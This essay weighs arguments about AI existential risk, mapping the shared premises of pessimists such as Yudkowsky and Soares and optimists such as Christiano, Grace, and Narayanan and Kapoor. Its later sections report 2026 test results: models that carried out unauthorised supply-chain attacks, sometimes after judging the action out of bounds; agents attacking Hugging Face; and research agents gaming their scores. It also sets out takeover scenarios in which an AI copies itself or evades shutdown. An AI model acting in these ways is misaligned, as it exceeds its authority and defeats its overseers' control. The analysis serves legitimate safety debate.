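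- **Item 21:** Human abilities carried over from the ancestral environment to Moon landings, but human aims stopped tracking reproduction.
- **Item 22:** General intelligence has a simple core, which is why people can walk on the Moon. Alignment has no such core, and natural selection never hit on a plain desire for reproductive fitness.

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), uses human evolution twice to argue for the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities outrun its alignment. First, he says that apes ate because they were hungry, and that when their descendants became able to reason about genetic fitness, they invented condoms instead of pursuing it. Later, he considers the objection that some larger organisation would already have a slightly weaker AI and could use it to keep the stronger one in check. He answers that humans broke sharply with the trend among animals,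 and now far outperform other animals in airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the case again in their 2025 book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they use it to warn anyone who thinks that selecting friendly AIs will yield friendly AIs. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained that a taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat healthily, but leads them to Oreos and Doritos now that they can make them.

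Soares also has an argument that doesn't depend on evolution, and it resembles the claim about a simple core in item 22. He argues that many kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately, but nothing comparable pulls its objectives towards the ones its developers prefer. Showing that evolution is a bad guide to AI would remove one of his reasons but not this one.

### Whether evolution is a good guide to training

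In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says that animal breeding would be a better comparison, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way, at least within the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully, it might break down only far beyond present human abilities.

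A staff member at Yudkowsky's institute, speaking personally, answered that breeders get what they want only in the traits they watch. Breeders who wanted pugs also got dogs with breathing problems, even though they started from an animal they knew well. Similarly, tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so natural selection never acted on how tigers look to people.

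A critic who agrees that the danger is terrible objected to this reply. Neural networks tend to learn the simplest behaviour that fits their training examples, and developers can supply billions of examples, whereas nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English. So, in the critic's view, pessimists have to show that the simplest behaviour that fits the examples is harmful, not only that many strange behaviours would fit them.

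The most thorough attack on the analogy is Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). It won the $50,000 first prize in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

Pope first explains the human leap. He assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genes once. Before culture, everything an animal learned died with it. If people pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learn, knowledge builds up about 100,000 times faster than genes change. He argues that AI developers can't get a similar speedup, because they already put most of their computing power into one big training run instead of millions of tiny ones.

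Pope also denies that human behavior is evidence of how a trained system behaves in new surroundings. Brains keep learning throughout life, so a Stone Age hunter and an office worker are the results of two different training runs, and we should expect the same system to turn out differently when trained on different data. One critic did not find this reassuring, because developers will also keep changing the data and the methods as they train more capable systems.

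Another critic disputes the biology, arguing that animals pass on learned behaviour through teaching and imitation, and that it would be surprising if evolution had left so large a gain unused. Perhaps culture itself was the leap, because it began a second search for useful tricks, such as fire and trade. We can't rule out a similar leap in AI if we don't know what caused the human one. A commenter replied that teaching and imitation among animals are far weaker than speech.

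Pope has also described his disagreement with Soares in terms of likelihood ratios. As he sees it, Soares thinks the human leap was nearly certain if learning processes in general tend to produce such leaps, and very unlikely otherwise. Pope thinks the leap was nearly certain either way, because of the peculiar way evolution works, so it is no evidence of a general tendency.

The critic who found no comfort in the two training runs replied that everybody would be reassured if human abilities had grown slowly over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness, so the real history must be at least a little worrying. This follows from the rules of probability, but the worry can be very small. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance, before looking at the history, that a general tendency to leap exists. Suppose also that the real history had a 99 per cent chance of happening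 if the tendency exists and a 95 per cent chance if it doesn't. The reassuring history would have lowered the probability of a tendency to 17 per cent, while the real one raises it only to 51 per cent.

Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy but remains mostly pessimistic. He thinks Pope explains how people transmit ideas but not how they judge them and build on the good ones. An AI that could do all of this would keep discovering options that its training never covered. When he wrote, he thought no publicly available model could do it to any significant degree.

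Byrnes instead imagines a designer called Ev, who wants people to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain, tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and people who take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. Ev stands for the programmers, and a lifetime of human learning stands for training, so Pope's objection about two training runs no longer applies. Byrnes accepts that programmers can supervise their AI much more closely than Ev did. But the facts that surprise Ev are the same facts about modern people that Yudkowsky uses, so a list that includes both comparisons has only one observation behind them.

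People also disagree about what the observation is. As Byrnes summarises them, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace think evolution did reasonably well. People are nowhere near maximising their fitness, but they still want and have children, and they have not died out.

### Well-behaved chatbots in the optimists' arguments

Present chatbots understand what people ask of them, including moral questions, and mostly do it. Optimists draw at least three conclusions from this.

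One conclusion is that AI can easily learn human values. Pope points out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't select them for caring about it. Human values appear throughout a language model's training, so developers have something to reinforce.

Another claim is that training gives developers control. In the essay "AI is easy to control", Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. Byrnes is much more pessimistic in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He objects that a person can hide a desire for years without the brain's own learning erasing it, so the essay's argument doesn't apply to brains and may not apply to an AI that learns as they do. Belrose answers that the argument needs only that developers align a system by adjusting its internal numbers directly, whether or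 not the system resembles today's language models. So far, the evidence that this method works comes mostly from today's models.

The remaining conclusion is that alignment keeps pace with ability. In his prize essay, Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in ability, and expects none of the techniques to clash catastrophically with any of the advances. This is a forecast about 88 pairs, which he urges researchers to test by picking pairs at random. A critic noted that the models involved all have similar abilities. Pope replied that he was defending a narrower claim, that having AI systems do AI research wouldn't by itself undo alignment. Even if all 88 pairs passed the test, the results would all come from one family of models.

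Beren Millidge reaches a similar conclusion from a different observation. In Byrnes's summary, Millidge and Pope argue that people can usually say what they want long before they know how to get it. For example, Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he knows he is against making one. An AI could therefore learn preferences about things that nobody can do yet. This observation is about people, so it should be counted separately from the evidence about chatbots.

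#### Understanding values and holding them

Pessimists answer that an AI can know what people value without valuing it. Christiano accepts part of this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks an AI trained to imitate someone trying to be nice would be more likely to model the process that produced the examples than to learn a general habit of niceness.

In 2022, Soares wrote that he wouldn't count good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way. He argued that chimps follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this hardly makes a smarter chimp more likely than a smarter squirrel to give up hunger and eat purely for the sake of its genes. He said two things might change his mind, a technical understanding of intelligence or AI passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He couldn't say in advance what the thresholds were, and he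 admitted that people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the AI company Mechanize complains that the 2025 book likewise offers parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence.

The thought experiment about human history also works against Soares. If chatbots had been hopeless at moral questions, pessimists would surely have counted that as bad news, so the chatbots' competence has to count as good news. It is strong evidence that a model can learn what people want, but weak evidence that a much more capable model would keep doing what people want, because an AI whose good behaviour will fail later would also behave well now.

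Pessimists often add that people know what natural selection built them for and don't care. On Clearer Thinking, Soares similarly used the Oreo example to argue that the helpfulness of today's AI probably won't last. But the reason for discounting that helpfulness doesn't depend on evolution. If evolution is already on the list as a reason for pessimism, using it to dismiss the chatbots shouldn't give it more weight.

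### The observation table

To catch this kind of repetition, you can list the observations in one column and the arguments in another, then draw a line wherever an argument relies on an observation. If several lines lead from one observation, you can note the question it helps answer in each argument and count the observation once for each distinct question.

| Observation | Question | Arguments that use the answer |
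|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Do people aim at reproductive fitness itself? | Items 16 and 22; the 2025 book |
| Human evolution | Did their behaviour still serve it after they gained new technology? | Items 15, 21 and 22; Soares; the 2025 book |
| Human evolution | Did human abilities spread quickly to tasks that selection never tested? | Items 15, 21 and 22; Soares |
| Well-behaved chatbots | Can a model learn what people want? | Values are easy to learn |
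| Well-behaved chatbots | Does training make a model mostly do what people ask? | Training gives control |
| Well-behaved chatbots | Has this lasted as models improved? | Alignment keeps pace with ability |
| People's knowledge of their own wishes | Can people judge outcomes they can't yet bring about? | Millidge's argument |

Human behaviour changed after new technology. Suppose a reader thinks the way it changed is three times as likely if an AI's good behaviour would also fail in new conditions as if it wouldn't. A reader who starts at even odds and multiplies by three for each of items 15, 21 and 22, Soares's essay and the book reaches odds of 243 to 1, as if all five had separate evidence. Counting the observation once gives odds of 3 to 1.

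The table also shows how many rows each objection affects. Cannell and Grace dispute only whether people's behaviour still serves reproduction, so their objection does not affect the other two evolution rows. Pope denies that evolution resembles AI training in the ways that matter, which would remove all three rows from the pessimists' case. If Byrnes is right that future AI may learn more like brains do, the optimists could lose much of the support in all three chatbot rows.

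## Mapping the premises that optimistic arguments share

The arguments on optimists' lists also share premises. Christiano's 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky are a natural place to start, because he wrote them in response to the 43 items already mapped.

### Christiano's 27 disagreements

The table below applies the negation test to the items in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. As with Yudkowsky's list, another reader would classify some of them differently.

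| Premise | Items that state it or argue for it | Other items that need it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities rise without a decisive jump | 4, 9, 10 | 2, 3, 7, 15 |
| Developers can learn from experiments and failures before the dangerous level | 1, 16 | 7 |
| Developers train future AI much as they train today's networks | 20, 22, 23 | 3, 9, 15, 18, 24, 25 |
| Governments can respond to the danger | 6 | 5 |
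| People can check work they couldn't have done themselves | 19 | 24 |

Nine items (1 to 4, 7, 9, 10, 15 and 16) depend on gradual progress, usable feedback or both. In item 2, Christiano objects to stories in which one AI suddenly builds nanotechnology and overpowers everyone, because he thinks somewhat weaker systems will come first and will already have either killed people in more boring ways or hugely advanced human research. In item 3, he doubts that an AI could hide its abilities while it waits to strike, because developers constantly train for impressive work and so weed out systems that hold back. In item 4, he expects AI to get better at improving AI gradually, by doing research as people do. In item 7, he expects AI to speed up alignment research considerably by the time it doubles the pace of AI research overall. If AI went from a modest helper to a match for humanity in a week,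 all four arguments would fail.

Nine items also need future AI to resemble present-day networks, including three (3, 9 and 15) of the nine that need gradual progress or feedback. For example, Yudkowsky expects AIs to cooperate by reading one another's code, but Christiano answers in item 23 that early systems will be too messy for that and will have to judge each other by their behaviour, as people do. In item 25, he argues that developers will train AI mainly for research, so it may become superhuman at research no later than it does at manipulating people. Either argument could fail if developers switched to a very different kind of AI.

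Eight items (8, 11 to 14, 17, 26 and 27) need none of these premises, because they criticise Yudkowsky's reasoning. In item 11, for instance, Christiano says that the failure of Yudkowsky's institute to find a formula for corrigibility is little evidence that corrigibility is unworkable. In item 13, he says that objections to one way of carrying out a research project don't rule out the ways future researchers might choose. These criticisms could all be right whatever AI turns out to be like. But someone who finds that an argument for doom is worthless should return to the probability they had before hearing it, not a lower one.

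Christiano's view shows that gradual progress alone gives little reassurance. He thinks AI could go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition within years, possibly months, and that a catastrophe could well be an abrupt coup with no agreed warning beforehand. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a novel challenge with very high stakes, and COVID lowered his confidence. He says in item 1 that developers can learn a lot before the critical try, but that nothing forces them to solve alignment before they build AGI. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder without making the scientific one much harder. Anyone who cites his list as a reason to expect safety therefore needs an added premise about institutions, and he doubts that premise.

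### A second list that matched the first

One commenter on Christiano's post had privately written down their disagreements with Yudkowsky's list when it came out. They compared these with Christiano's disagreements and found 11 points in common.

The commenter wrote before Christiano published, so neither could have copied the other. Most of the points they share concern Yudkowsky's text. Both noticed, for example, that he moves from saying that an alignment method doesn't obviously work to treating it as doomed, and that he argues too little for his confidence about sudden gains in ability. Because they found these flaws separately, the flaws are probably real.

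Other shared points are predictions, such as that AI systems will try to deceive people before they are good at it. If one of these is false, both people probably made the mistake because they had read much the same research and seen the same trends. So their agreement is better evidence that Yudkowsky's case has gaps than that the future will be gradual.

The lists also differ on whether the market will force companies to solve alignment in time. The commenter thought that many commercial uses of AI might depend on solving alignment problems, since nobody can sell a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. Christiano expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so he thinks the market won't force a solution until it is too late. The commenter's version of the feedback premise is therefore stronger than Christiano's, although both are optimists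 compared with Yudkowsky.

Counting such comments as votes would be a mistake, because people whose private lists looked nothing like Christiano's had less reason to post a comparison. On the other hand, Yudkowsky asked why the commenter had kept the list private, and wondered whether people had been afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did.

Another commenter agreed with almost all of Christiano's list but doubted part of item 22, which said that AI would make human work on alignment obsolete while still weaker than people in many ways. Christiano withdrew the claim.

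### Grace's other gaps

In her essay, Grace divides the basic case for catastrophe into three claims: that superhuman AI will pursue goals, that those goals will be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and that AI systems with such goals will be able to take control of the future. Besides her objections about goal-directedness, she lists 14 other gaps in the argument.

Several of the optimistic arguments concern how good an AI's values have to be. People's values differ, so a future run by a slightly misaligned AI might be no worse than one run by another person. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, meaning that leaving out one component, such as boredom, could produce a future in which the same perfect moment repeats forever. Grace answers that a face without a nose also looks badly wrong, but programs that learn faces from many pictures hardly ever leave out the nose. Leaving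 something out is a mistake people make when they write down human values from memory. Her answer depends on the premise that future AI will learn from examples, as today's networks do. She makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to have the values its developers want, because its real values could be anything.

An AI might also care only about the near future. Someone who mainly wants to win their current chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to become a better player. Grace doesn't know whether training on short-term goals tends to produce long-term ones.

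Other gaps concern power. Grace disputes the second species argument because she thinks people get their power largely from sharing and accumulating discoveries, and much less from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the world. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A machine somewhat cleverer than one person is therefore unlikely to outdo a whole society. This argument applies only while the machine's lead is modest, and Grace says that AI systems might still take power in the long run as they improve.

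She also compares AI agents with people who have AI tools. An AI artist might have been far faster than a human artist in 2015 but hardly faster than one in late 2022, when people had image generators. If the gap between agents and people with tools stays small, buyers may prefer the people, because nobody can yet verify what an agent values. Some tasks also leave little room to do better than people already do. No machine can beat a good player at noughts and crosses, and AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. And most goals give little reason to take over the universe, because doing so takes an enormous amount of effort and resources. Grace, for example, wants romance in her life and doesn't expect world conquest to be the best way to find it. She concedes that conquest would be easier for an AI, so the argument depends on how much easier.

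Her last gap uses a method that is useful for finding hidden premises. She replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the basic case. Corporations pursue goals, seek resources and are hard to give exactly the right aims, yet few people expect them to end humanity. A pessimist could answer that corporations consist of people, or that they aren't clever or coherent enough to be that dangerous. The pessimist then has to add that difference to the argument about AI as a premise.

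Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Three arguments from the press

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a January 2025 paper by the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six colleagues, reconstructs three arguments that critics make mostly in interviews and opinion pieces.

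The Distraction Argument has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to focus discussion on the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm that AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the first premise. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They also note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Even if the argument were sound, it couldn't lower the probability of catastrophe, because its conclusion is about where people should direct their attention and could be true in a world heading for catastrophe.

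The Argument from Human Frailty was the opening example of a hidden premise. Its first premise is that AI threatens humanity only because of human frailty. Critics can offer counterexamples, such as separate research teams whose harmless discoveries become dangerous in combination. A defender can reply that failing to foresee this is a frailty too, but if every mistake counts as frailty, the premise is true by definition and gives no guidance about what to do. The argument also depends on people improving in time, and Swoboda and colleagues point out that if superintelligence is dangerous, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly.

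The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument lists decisions that people would have to make before a superintelligence could destroy them:

- whether to build it
- whether to give up control of the resources it needs
- whether to automate the whole economy
- whether to let it control weapons of mass destruction
- whether to leave it running once it becomes a threat

Steven Pinker's short version of the argument is that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. The paper's formal version concludes only that people *have the ability* to prevent disaster. To conclude that disaster is unlikely, an optimist also needs the premise that people will use that ability.

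Swoboda and colleagues think that relying on the last four checkpoints means underestimating a superintelligence, which could earn its own money, break into weapons systems and copy itself before anyone could switch it off. The first checkpoint depends on two unstated premises, that people will recognise dangerous AI before they build it and that they will cooperate to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

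The number of checkpoints also makes the argument look stronger than it is. If each of the five has an independent 50 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 97 per cent. Suppose instead that all five depend on people recognising the danger, which has a 60 per cent chance, and that if people do recognise it, each checkpoint independently works five times out of six. Each still has a 50 per cent chance of working, but the chance that at least one works falls to about 60 per cent. The real figure may be higher, since a later checkpoint gives people another opportunity to notice the danger, but that helps only if the later checkpoints can still work.

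### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the most developed optimistic picture. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world, but over decades and under human control. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the decision to use them, and their spread through society. Methods can improve quickly, but the later stages have their own speed limits.

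Their evidence comes from how AI and earlier technology have worked in practice. Of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child abuse, most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs had included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which point a prediction would be too late to be useful. Electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work before they benefited.

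This argument depends on gradual *impacts*, which is a different premise from gradual improvement in ability. Narayanan and Kapoor say it holds even if progress in methods speeds up without limit. It also isn't specific to language models. So it depends little on two premises that support much of Christiano's list.

In September 2025 they restated the core of the thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that a long causal chain connects an increase in ability to its effect on society, and that "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed," so people have many opportunities to intervene. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is hard to reconcile with this view, because the agents were taking part in a test, and most of them were copies of a model that OpenAI had not released. A defender could count a test connected to the internet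 as deployment, but in that case the chain between ability and harm was very short.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain in the newsletter which parts of the thesis can fail separately. The economic part rests on barriers to adoption. The safety part rests mainly on the claim that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this isn't especially hard. Someone who accepts a few basic premises can accept one part and reject the other. The most important of these premises is that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it. They think people with good tools will mostly keep up with AI, and predicted, for example, that it wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections. Grace's points about tools and headroom support the same premise, although she presents them as open questions.

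Narayanan and Kapoor add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong. We should expect this when many arguments depend on one causal picture. In a footnote, they say their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

They returned to the safety part in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their economics but not their view of the risks. They agreed that the economic and safety claims need different support, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. Their case on misuse rests on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt. They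 take computer security as their model. Automated tools there find software flaws far faster than people can, but defenders had those tools too and used them to fix systems.

They don't expect the same thing to happen by itself with AI. Schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended, and freely available models are only months behind the best ones. Governments have so far done little to improve resilience, which these optimists blame partly on the United States being bad at ordinary policymaking. So the optimists whose argument depends most on capable institutions also doubt that those institutions are ready.

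### The arguments against the premises

The table below shows which of five candidate premises each of the main arguments relies on. "Limited lead" means that AI won't get far ahead of people who have their own AI tools. An empty row means the argument relies on none of the five.

| Argument | Like today's networks | No decisive jump | Early, fixable failures | Institutions act and keep control | Limited lead |
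|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: experiments teach developers in time | | partly | needs | | |
| Christiano: AI speeds up alignment research before it is dangerous | | needs | needs | | |
| Christiano: training never has to survive a drastic change | needs | needs | | | |
| Christiano: ordinary policy has better odds than a pivotal act | | | | needs | |
| Christiano: checking is easier than doing | | | | | |
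| Grace: slightly wrong values may be good enough | needs | | | | |
| Grace: AI may care only about the near future | | | | | |
| Grace: intelligence gives little power without a society's help | | needs | | partly | |
| Grace: buyers avoid agents they can't trust | | | | needs | needs |
| Grace: many tasks leave little headroom | | | | | needs |
| Grace: takeover is rarely worth the cost | | | | | needs |
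| Grace: the case would also condemn corporations | | | | | |
| Press critics: talk of doom is a distraction | | | | | |
| Press critics: reduce human frailty | | | needs | needs | |
| Press critics: people will pass several checkpoints | | | needs | needs | partly |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: AI changes the economy slowly | | | | partly | |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: control works without alignment | | | | needs | needs |
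| Narayanan and Kapoor: societies can absorb misuse | | | needs | needs | |

Eight of the 18 arguments rely at least partly on the premise about institutions, more than rely on any other premise. The count depends on which arguments go into the table, but the pattern suggests two kinds of optimism. Christiano distrusts institutions and relies mostly on the continuity of the technology, while Narayanan and Kapoor and the press critics rely mostly on institutions. A list combining their arguments would look long and varied, but Christiano has argued against the premise that the others need most.

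Four arguments have empty rows, and only two of them give a positive reason to expect safety. Christiano's claim about checking has a premise of its own, that what holds in ordinary research will hold for proposals from a superhuman AI, and Yudkowsky disputes it. Grace's claim about the near future assumes that training on short tasks won't create long-term aims. In her comparison with corporations, Grace only asks the pessimist to state a missing premise, and the Distraction Argument isn't about the size of the risk.

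### Whether optimists assume their premises

Pessimists complain that optimists assume these premises instead of arguing for them. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a reader's discussion of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, notes that the view assumes AI won't present the kinds of danger imagined by people who expect superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six theses from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control without alignment is enough, and that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is right, it has no bearing on whether the premises are true.

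The complaint has some merit. Narayanan and Kapoor say they set out to state a worldview rather than defend a proposition, and Christiano says he states most of his disagreements without argument. Grace is the most careful of them, since she claims only that she doesn't know how to fill the gaps.

The optimists reply that when neither side can prove its premises, it is better to extend what people have already observed. Narayanan and Kapoor call their framework a "historically grounded default" against which people can compare more exceptional accounts. Christiano makes a similar point about Yudkowsky, who expects the nature of AI to change a lot. Christiano thinks that if Yudkowsky had made concrete predictions over the previous ten years, he would have lost many of them to people who expected more continuity.

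This reply is stronger for some premises than for others. The record of slow adoption is long and covers several technologies, so it gives a real reason to expect adoption to stay slow. Steady progress so far does little to favour either side, because a pessimist who expects a jump only once AI can do its own research also predicts steady progress until then. The record on control mostly covers machines that were less capable overall than the people in charge of them, and pessimists expect that to change. The optimists' own evidence on institutions is mixed.

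Pessimists rely on unproven premises too, including the premise that AI systems will pursue goals coherently. If both sides merely assume their premises, the reasonable response is to give each premise an intermediate probability. Treating a premise as the default doesn't justify a probability much more extreme than its track record supports.

### What one broken link achieves

An optimist also needs to prove less than a pessimist, because refuting one step of a conjunctive case defeats it. Suppose a case for catastrophe has five steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance of catastrophe by that route is 59 per cent, and it drops to zero if a critic proves any step false.

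Most of the optimists' items show that a step is unproven, not that it is false. If that lowers the probability of one step from 90 to 50 per cent, the total is still 33 per cent. To get the total below 1 per cent by attacking that step alone, a critic would have to lower its probability below about 1.5 per cent. Several weaker objections could together have the same effect if they don't share a premise.

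Refuting a step also closes only the routes that need it. Suppose an optimist gives a 90 per cent chance that AI's abilities will rise without a decisive jump. They think catastrophe is 50 per cent likely after a jump and 10 per cent likely without one. Their total is

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 14 per cent.

If they became certain that there will be no jump, the total would fall only to 10 per cent, because the danger on the gradual path would remain. Even if nine of Christiano's 27 items were right about gradual progress and feedback, he could still consistently say that AI has a good chance of disempowering humanity.

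To go lower, the optimist has to say why the gradual path is safe, and most of the arguments in the table rely on institutions for this. Suppose the optimist gives an 80 per cent chance that institutions will act and keep control. The chance of catastrophe on the gradual path is 2 per cent if they do and 42 per cent if they don't, which again averages 10 per cent. Raising the optimist's confidence in institutions from 80 to 95 per cent would cut the risk on that path to 4 per cent, while ten more arguments that progress will be gradual would leave it at 10 per cent.

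## Testing whether early failures will teach developers enough

Pessimists need at least one decisive problem to appear only when it is too late to correct, while optimists need such problems to appear earlier and be fixable. A single finding about when these problems appear can therefore strengthen one side's list of arguments and weaken the other's.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano distinguishes having only one critical try at alignment from learning nothing before it. He points out that developers already have, for instance, small models of alignment failures to study and standards for interpretability that they can't yet meet. But early tests may miss a weakness that only the critical try exposes, and nothing stops an impatient developer from going ahead despite a known flaw.

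With that distinction in place, the two versions of the premise are:

- **Pessimistic:** at least one problem that could by itself cause a permanent loss of control will stay hidden, or resist repair, until a system able to defeat humanity is running.
- **Optimistic:** every such problem will appear earlier in some form, developers will notice it, their repair will carry over to stronger systems, and they will hold back until it does.

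The optimistic version is harder to satisfy because it must hold for every decisive problem. Suppose there are ten, each with a 90 per cent chance of appearing early and being fixed. The chance that all ten appear early and are fixed is about 35 per cent if the problems are independent, and 90 per cent if they all turn out the same way.

Both versions allow for some problems to appear early, so evidence of early problems doesn't distinguish between the two. The raters in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* disagreed about how much researchers would learn from an early example. One noted that researchers can look in weaker systems for examples of problems expected later, such as a model tampering with its own reward signal. Another expected some differences of degree to become differences in kind.

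The likelihood ratios below are rough judgements, and a ratio above 1 favours the optimistic version.

### Steady averages and sudden changes

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, and the best score on it has risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024. In figures from September 2026, Anthropic rated its Claude models as leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, but found no sustained doubling of research speed from AI.

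Both Christiano and the pessimists who expect a later jump would have predicted a steady index up to now, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The pessimists could also point to the rise from 1 to 26 per cent. The period that matters most for this dispute may just be starting. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, and the system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes it as the company's first released model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

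A steady average can also hide sudden changes in particular behaviours. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether OpenAI's models would carry out a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people use, when their task didn't authorise it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, though it faced a smaller set of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2 per cent. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and then took it anyway.

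The institute ran these tests in simulation, without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the models may have noticed that the situations weren't real. Pessimists can argue that a dangerous behaviour grew more than fourfold in one generation, while optimists can argue that testers saw the growth before release, when developers could still learn from it.

### Repairing failures that developers can measure

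The most direct evidence about repair comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents fix ten known faults in small language models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and following instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, inventing training methods and trying each one for about half an hour on a single chip.

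Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the model's original performance and perfect performance it closed on each of three to five benchmarks. They averaged these shares with the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root, so that an agent couldn't score well while neglecting one benchmark. If a method closes 80, 80 and 10 per cent of three gaps, the ordinary average is 57 per cent but the geometric mean is 40 per cent.

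The agents never saw the test questions or any part of one further benchmark for each fault. The top method improved performance on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on an idea. On the seven faults the researchers covered, the agents overtook the best human idea after about six hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

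In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version then scored 65 per cent on alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, so Sonnet 5's data doesn't account for all of its score.

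These results fit Christiano's prediction about AI speeding up alignment research. They also count against the view that such training only teaches a model to pass particular tests. But Yudkowsky doesn't deny in his list that developers can remove visible faults from weak systems. He expects the repairs to fail when the system becomes much more capable. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their gains would survive extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which would have been a closer test of his claim. The largest step up in model size was a factor of 4.7, and none of the models could have threatened anybody. A likelihood ratio of about 1.5 seems fair.

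Chen and colleagues describe other limits. New or rare faults have no benchmark for the agents to work toward. Some faults may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment is slow and repairs could fall behind gains in capability. The monitoring also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and it may have missed other cases.

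Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect worse trouble in research that has no clear score. They argue that even if the AI doesn't sabotage the work and a solution can be found, automated research could produce a convincing safety assessment with an error that neither people nor agents can spot. Developers would then believe they had aligned the next system when they had not. If this is right, success on ten measurable faults is weak evidence about the faults that would determine whether alignment succeeds.

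### Warnings that made companies stop

In 2026, several failures led OpenAI to stop or delay work. On August 7 it said it couldn't rule out that its upcoming Astra model had critical hacking abilities, and paused some of the work on it (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). On August 18, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments. Its largest planned runs stayed on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

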